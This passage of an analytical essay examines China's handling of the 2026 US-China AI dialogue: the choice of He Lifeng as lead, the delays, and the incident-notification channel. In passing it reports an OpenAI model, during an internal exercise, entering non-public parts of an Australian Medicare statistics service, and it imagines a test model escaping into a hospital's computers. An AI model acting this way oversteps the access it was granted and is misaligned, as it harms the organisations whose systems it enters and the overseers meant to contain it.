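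China could begin exchanging methods almost immediately, because this would not require regulating companies. Compulsory tests for public services would take longer, but the CAC and its usual partners could add them by amending rules they already enforce. The 2023 measures are a reasonable guide to how quickly they could do this if the leadership wanted them to.

Models used only inside a company are a harder problem. A developer might use an unreleased model to write code or improve its next model for months before releasing anything to the public. TC260's warning about self-improving AI applies to this period, but the 2023 measures exempt developers until they offer a public service. The CAC could plausibly take responsibility if American negotiators asked China to test models "before release". But if they asked for tests before a company used a powerful model internally, Beijing would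 first have to decide which agency should have access.

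## The 2026 dialogue and the search for a Chinese lead

When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new AI dialogue, Beijing had to decide who would speak for it. The two sides held their first exchange about four months later. A vice premier responsible for trade led the Chinese delegation. Within weeks, the Foreign Ministry, which had led in Geneva, told reporters to ask another department about the next meeting.

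### Four months without a named lead

The Foreign Ministry announced the dialogue on 19 May in reply to a reporter's question at a daily briefing. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments but gave no date, agenda or lead official (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to press reports that month, Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, took part in the preparatory contacts with the Americans. China's finance ministry has almost no part in governing AI, but it is the usual counterpart of the US Treasury, which would lead the American side.

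Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but they had not begun by late July. Quartz, citing a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources, wrote that the two governments were now planning to talk in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. One source in that report expected Beijing to spend a month consulting internally on whom to send. The Foreign Ministry had not commented publicly since May.

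The consultation is probably the best evidence from 2026 that divided authority slowed China down. If one Chinese body had been in charge of AI, Beijing would hardly have needed a month to choose a delegation. But the consultation cannot explain the whole delay, because the two governments were already aiming for September when it began. They also had not settled the venue or the agenda.

Beijing may also have struggled to choose people because Washington kept changing what it wanted to discuss. In May Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors, which in China would mainly concern the police and intelligence ministries. By mid-September he was open to discussing "shared risks" more generally, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. A few days later he proposed that the governments notify each other about AI safety problems, and by November he expected them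 to compare ways of testing models before release, which would involve the CAC and the technical institutes. An official choosing a Chinese delegation in August would have had to guess which of these topics the Americans would raise.

Quartz also reported that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. This counts against the view that Beijing uses generalist diplomats to avoid precise questions, since technical talks would invite such questions. But technical officials can explain their testing methods without having the authority to make commitments, so a government that wanted to avoid commitments might also favor technical talks.

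### An AI item in the trade talks

On 7 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry to confirm that the AI talks would take place within weeks and to say what China expected from them. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to China News Service's *中美将举行人工智能对话？中方：双方就AI问题保持沟通* (2026).

The exchange took place thirteen days later, on Sunday 20 September, during trade talks in New York. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, opposite Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries a Xinhua report, mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence. Lawder and Slodkowski (2026), in *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*, report that the meeting also covered plans for a "Board of Trade", through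 which the two countries would identify tariffs to cut.

Four days later the Ministry of Commerce confirmed that this had been the first AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), the ministry placed the dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" and said it would handle the follow-up work there too. Four months earlier, public statements about the dialogue had come from the Foreign Ministry.

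These Chinese announcements name He Lifeng but none of the officials who discussed AI with him, so it is unclear what the summer's consultation produced. If people from the CAC and MIIT sat beside him in New York, Beijing had combined a senior lead with some expertise, as critics of the Geneva talks wanted. If he brought only his usual trade team, the ministries may have failed to agree on whom to send, or Beijing may have been saving the technical officials for a later round. A list of participants would clarify this more than anything published about the meeting so far.

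### What the two governments agreed in September

The presidents approved the results during Xi's visit later that week. Each government published its own version. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese one, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised a White House fact sheet.

| | Chinese version | American version |
|---|---|---|
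| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Meet on the risks and benefits of SI |
| Next meeting | In November | By November |
| Incident channel | For AI-related incidents | For SI incidents |
| More detailed agenda | None published | Testing before release and human control, according to Bessent in November |

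The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials kept calling it AI. They may have accepted the term only for American documents, or the White House may have overstated what they accepted. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with other Chinese promises that only American officials have described.

The incident channel was the most concrete result. Bessent had proposed notifications in talks with He Lifeng on the Sunday, and both governments announced a channel by the following Saturday. Officials may well have discussed the idea beforehand, but China accepted an American proposal within a week of its appearing in the talks. That is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese negotiators cannot agree to anything. The agreement didn't yet require any Chinese agency to report anything.

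Setting up a working channel would be harder. Suppose a Chinese company is testing an unreleased model that gets out of its test environment and into an American hospital's computers. The company would first have to tell an agency in Beijing, perhaps the CAC or the police. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. The intelligence ministry might object that an alert would reveal what the model can do. If the Ministry of Commerce ran the channel because it runs the trade talks, it would depend on other bodies for every fact in the message. An alert could go out within hours only if those bodies had agreed in advance on who could send one.

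EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments' public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

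One incident shows how hard it could be to agree on a reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individuals' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have thought the incident too minor to report, while Beijing might have seen it as an American AI system intruding into a government database.

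The channel is a good test of whether Beijing fixes problems when the fix is politically easy. Naming an office to answer messages day and night, plausibly the cybersecurity centre CNCERT, would not upset the balance among Xi's senior colleagues much. If Beijing wanted the channel to work and still could not choose an office after a year, competition between agencies would be a likely reason. If it quickly chose an office that could receive alerts but never send them, that would suggest it wanted credit for the channel without the obligations. Two months of public silence is not enough to tell these possibilities apart, especially since Washington has not said who will staff its end either.

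### "Ask the responsible department"

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026), which relayed a Beijing Daily report. She did not name the department.

Someone who thinks divided authority is a real constraint could read the reply as an unusually open admission of it. The ministry that announced the dialogue in May apparently could not give the date of the next meeting, or was not allowed to. If China's diplomats have to send reporters elsewhere for a date, they lack the authority to negotiate the CAC's testing rules.

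The reply committed China to nothing, which could support the view that divided authority is a tactic. The reporter had asked for a date and the participants' rank, two of the easiest ways to judge how seriously a government takes a meeting. Mao gave neither and referred the question to a department she didn't name, which left no single office answerable for the next step.

The most likely explanation is more ordinary. A spokesperson has good reason not to answer for another ministry, and the Ministry of Commerce had said two weeks earlier that it would handle the follow-up, so an experienced reporter could work out whom to ask. The question was also slightly confusing because it asked about the dialogue's "first meeting", although the Ministry of Commerce had already counted the New York exchange as the first dialogue. Beijing may also not have had a date yet.

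The Foreign Ministry continued to state China's principles on AI, as Asia Society would expect, but left the practical arrangements to others. On 28 September Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep up exchanges through the dialogue "and other channels", but insisted that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 16 November a reporter asked Mao about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She criticised closed and exclusive "small circles" and said that the two governments were in contact about the coming summit, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

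Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was similarly vague on 10 November. Asked whether the two countries had held serious discussions about AI guardrails since the September summit, he said he knew of conversations "sort of at a -- at a technical level" but had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Both governments had given the dialogue to economic officials, and both foreign ministries sounded somewhat removed from it. Mao's reply therefore shows that the foreign ministry was no longer running the dialogue in Beijing. Her reply is about as likely whether divided authority is a real constraint or a tactic, so it is weak evidence for either.

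### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the round the presidents promised for November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date. By early December neither appears to have published an account of a separate round, so there is no list of who attended.

The technical conversations that Rubio mentioned may have been preparation for the round, or officials may have come to treat them as a replacement. The two sides might also have counted the Shenzhen summit as the round. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the presidents' meeting there would advance the new dialogue, according to the wire report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Or the round may have been delayed, as the first exchange was.

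The two governments' handling of the Board of Trade suggests that no formal AI round had taken place by the time of the Shenzhen summit. The board first met by video on 13 November, and China's Ministry of Commerce confirmed this within a week, according to Ng. The same ministry is responsible for following up the AI dialogue and would have had an obvious reason to announce an AI round before the presidents met. But governments sometimes keep technical meetings quiet, particularly meetings about how models could break into computer networks.

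If the round did slip, the delay alone would not show who was responsible. The agencies in Beijing might have disagreed about the delegation, Washington might have been unprepared, or both sides might have preferred to wait for the presidents' next meeting, in Miami in December.

### What "minimum guardrails" contain

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told NBC that he and Xi had discussed super intelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement. But Trump said they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum".

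What the guardrails would contain is therefore unknown. Trump did not name a type of model, a test, a deadline or an agency. Even Bessent's separate claim that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions was more specific. Xi's own call for human control of AI is compatible with minimum guardrails, but it is general enough to fit many other policies.

On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulations meant to "control and suppress SI" and would not allow them. An American official who turned the guardrails into a detailed proposal would have to keep it weak enough for Trump to accept. Until someone writes that proposal, Chinese agencies have no commitments to object to or break. Trump has said that the two leaders did not discuss the details, so the vagueness of the Shenzhen result should not be taken as evidence that China's negotiators lacked authority.

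### Whether the leaders' decisions ended the delay

Xi approved a dialogue in May, and his officials joined one in September. The delay is weak evidence of a real constraint, because Xi had agreed only to hold talks at some point. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether he gave his ministries a deadline or asked about the dialogue during the summer.

The exchange finally took place three days before Xi's visit to the United States. Beijing had also assembled a delegation on hacking shortly before Xi's 2015 visit to Washington. In both cases, an approaching summit seems to have prompted action that ordinary coordination had not. This fits the narrower constraint reading, in which negotiators lack authority until the leadership pays attention to the issue. It would also fit a tactic of holding back until a summit, when even a small concession attracts publicity.

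The Board of Trade is a useful comparison because tariffs fall within He Lifeng's portfolio and China wants Washington to lower them. The presidents agreed in May to both the board and the AI dialogue. The White House said the board began operating in the week of Xi's visit, according to CBS News, but its first meeting came almost two months later. By either date, the board started no sooner than the AI dialogue. A four-month wait therefore seems fairly normal for these two governments, even on a subject where China has a clear lead official and an obvious interest.

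The comparison is imperfect because officials had to work out which tariffs to cut on about $30 billion of goods in each direction before the trade board could do much, whereas a first conversation about AI needed little preparation. American delays could also have held up both projects. But anyone who attributes the AI delay to China's divided authority over AI has to explain why the trade board took at least as long.

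Since September, the Board of Trade has met, and the two governments plan a working group on agriculture under it. The AI dialogue has no confirmed second round and no publicly named staff for its channel. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that agricultural trade was more straightforward than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy. Divided authority could be one reason AI is harder, but the two governments also disagree much more about AI than about agricultural trade.

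### Access to Xi instead of authority over AI

Beijing chose He Lifeng, who has access to Xi, over a lead with direct authority over AI. He Lifeng cannot commit the agencies under Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang, but he runs the office of a commission that Xi chairs, so he can take a proposal to Xi. His links to the planning agency may also help.

Each of the obvious alternatives would have had a drawback. A senior official from the CAC could have committed the regulator but not the planning agency, and would have ranked well below Bessent. Ding could have spoken for science policy and economic planning, but as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee he might have been too senior to negotiate regularly with an American cabinet secretary. A vice foreign minister would have had less authority at home than the others. Because power is divided, Beijing had no ideal candidate below Xi, so it was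 sensible to pick someone who could get decisions from him.

Liu He, also a vice premier, had access too, but Beijing still cut back his draft trade deal in 2019. He Lifeng might similarly find that others in the leadership opposed an AI promise he considered settled. His risk would be greater because fewer of the bodies affected by an AI agreement report to him.

Washington's choice probably mattered more than any of this. He Lifeng and Bessent already led the trade talks, which had reached their eighth round by September. Once Trump had assigned the AI talks to Bessent, his Treasury secretary, Beijing would have needed a special reason to pair him with someone other than He. Liao Min's part in the preparations also suggests that Beijing was matching Washington's choice, since a finance official would otherwise be an odd person to prepare talks on AI. The timing fits too, as Bessent's role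 was public by July, when Beijing was reportedly still consulting.

Bessent's role still left Beijing free to name a separate lead for the technical work, as governments often do when a minister is nominally in charge of talks. The July report suggests that the choice of ministries below the lead was still open even after Bessent's appointment was known. If China later names an official from the CAC or the planning agency to run the working-level talks, that would reveal more about who has authority over AI than He Lifeng's appointment did.

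Beijing may also have liked having AI in the trade talks. Its diplomats had complained in Geneva about export controls, without success. In trade talks, Chinese negotiators can more easily suggest that progress on safety depends on progress on chips. Linking the two would give them a bargaining advantage without pretending that another ministry had blocked a deal. There is no public evidence that Beijing asked to include AI for this reason.

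He Lifeng's appointment is weak evidence against the tactical reading. If Beijing had wanted an envoy who could only talk, it could have sent someone much less powerful. But an overloaded trade negotiator can also leave AI until the end of the agenda, with little time to discuss it. The appointment also suits Xi if he wants to keep authority divided, because He Lifeng has to go back to Xi whenever a promise would bind agencies outside the economic portfolio.

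### How much of the slow progress was American

The American side contributed to the lack of results. At the September summit, Trump approved the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent could therefore propose notifications and exchanges about testing, but probably not limits on what companies could build. Xi had little reason to overrule his ministries to secure a promise that Washington did not want to make.

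American policy also made cooperation less attractive to China. In July Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to their best models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The supply-chain agreement with nine other countries came shortly before the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, Washington announced further restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Xiao Qian had warned that new sanctions just before a meeting would deepen distrust.

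The chip announcement came too late to be the whole explanation. The two sides had not fixed a date by the middle of the month, as they probably would have if they had been ready for a November round. Beijing might have known that the restrictions were coming and held back, but it usually makes such protests openly, as when it suspended the nuclear arms talks in 2024. Nothing similar seems to have happened to the AI dialogue, and Xi went ahead with the summit.

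American reluctance explains the thin content of the dialogue better than it explains why Beijing has not announced its arrangements. Trump's dislike of regulation is a good reason for the lack of agreement on testing requirements. But China could still have named an office for a channel that both presidents had approved, and published the names of the officials who would discuss AI. Washington has not published its own arrangements either, so Beijing may be waiting to match them, as it seems to have done when it chose He Lifeng.

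The summit in Miami could bring another announcement, which might well assign staff to the channel or set a new date for the missing round. If decisions come only when the presidents meet, that would again show that Xi's attention can move the Chinese system. It would be more informative if Chinese agencies named a contact or held a technical round between summits, when he is less likely to be watching.
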